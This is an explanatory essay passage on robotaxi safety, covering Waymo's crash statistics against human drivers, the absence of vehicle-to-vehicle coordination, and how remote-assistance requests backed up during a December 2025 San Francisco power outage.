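Robotaxis already carry passengers without coordinating with other makers' cars. Slashdot's *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%* (2026) reports that, by Waymo's count, its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over about 271 million driverless miles through June 2026. That works out to roughly 185 crashes instead of 1,025.

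An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers, with 1.28 crashes per million miles compared with 4.06, over about 50 million miles (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles but only 35% lower in San Francisco (ABC7 San Francisco, *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco*, 2026).

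These results are good evidence that a car without V2V coordination can drive more safely than people do. Few cars on US roads have V2V, so messages from other makers' cars must have contributed almost nothing. The figures do not show whether V2V would prevent some of the remaining crashes, such as those with vehicles that the robotaxi could not see in time.

Robotaxis do depend on another kind of link, to remote staff, and that link was overloaded during a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025. A fire at a substation cut off 130,000 homes and businesses, Fortune (2025) reported, and traffic signals went dark across the city. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask for confirmation before they proceed. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars asked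 for confirmation at about the same time that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Some cars stopped in the middle of intersections, and other drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo then paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

A small shortage of staff can cause long delays. If cars send 25 requests a minute and the staff can answer 20, then after half an hour 150 requests are waiting, and a new one waits seven and a half minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the outage also hit mobile phone networks, and warned that hundreds of stalled robotaxis could be a danger in an earthquake or fire.

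Asking for help is a reasonable fallback when one car can't work out what to do, but it works badly when every car in a city needs help at once. V2V could also fail for many cars at once. If a jammer or a software fault cut off messages to all the cars in an area and each one stopped, they would block the road, including for emergency vehicles. A fallback for a widespread failure should let cars keep moving, at lower speeds and with longer gaps, and leave the road if they have to stop.

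Waymo's remedy was to give its cars more information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. These messages make a car less cautious, but they are consistent with the asymmetric rule because the car can see for itself that the signal is dark and check for cross traffic.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society notes that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult for a system that treats each car as independent. Direct radio between the cars could help them agree on an order even when the mobile network is down, as long as each can still drive away safely if the radio fails too.
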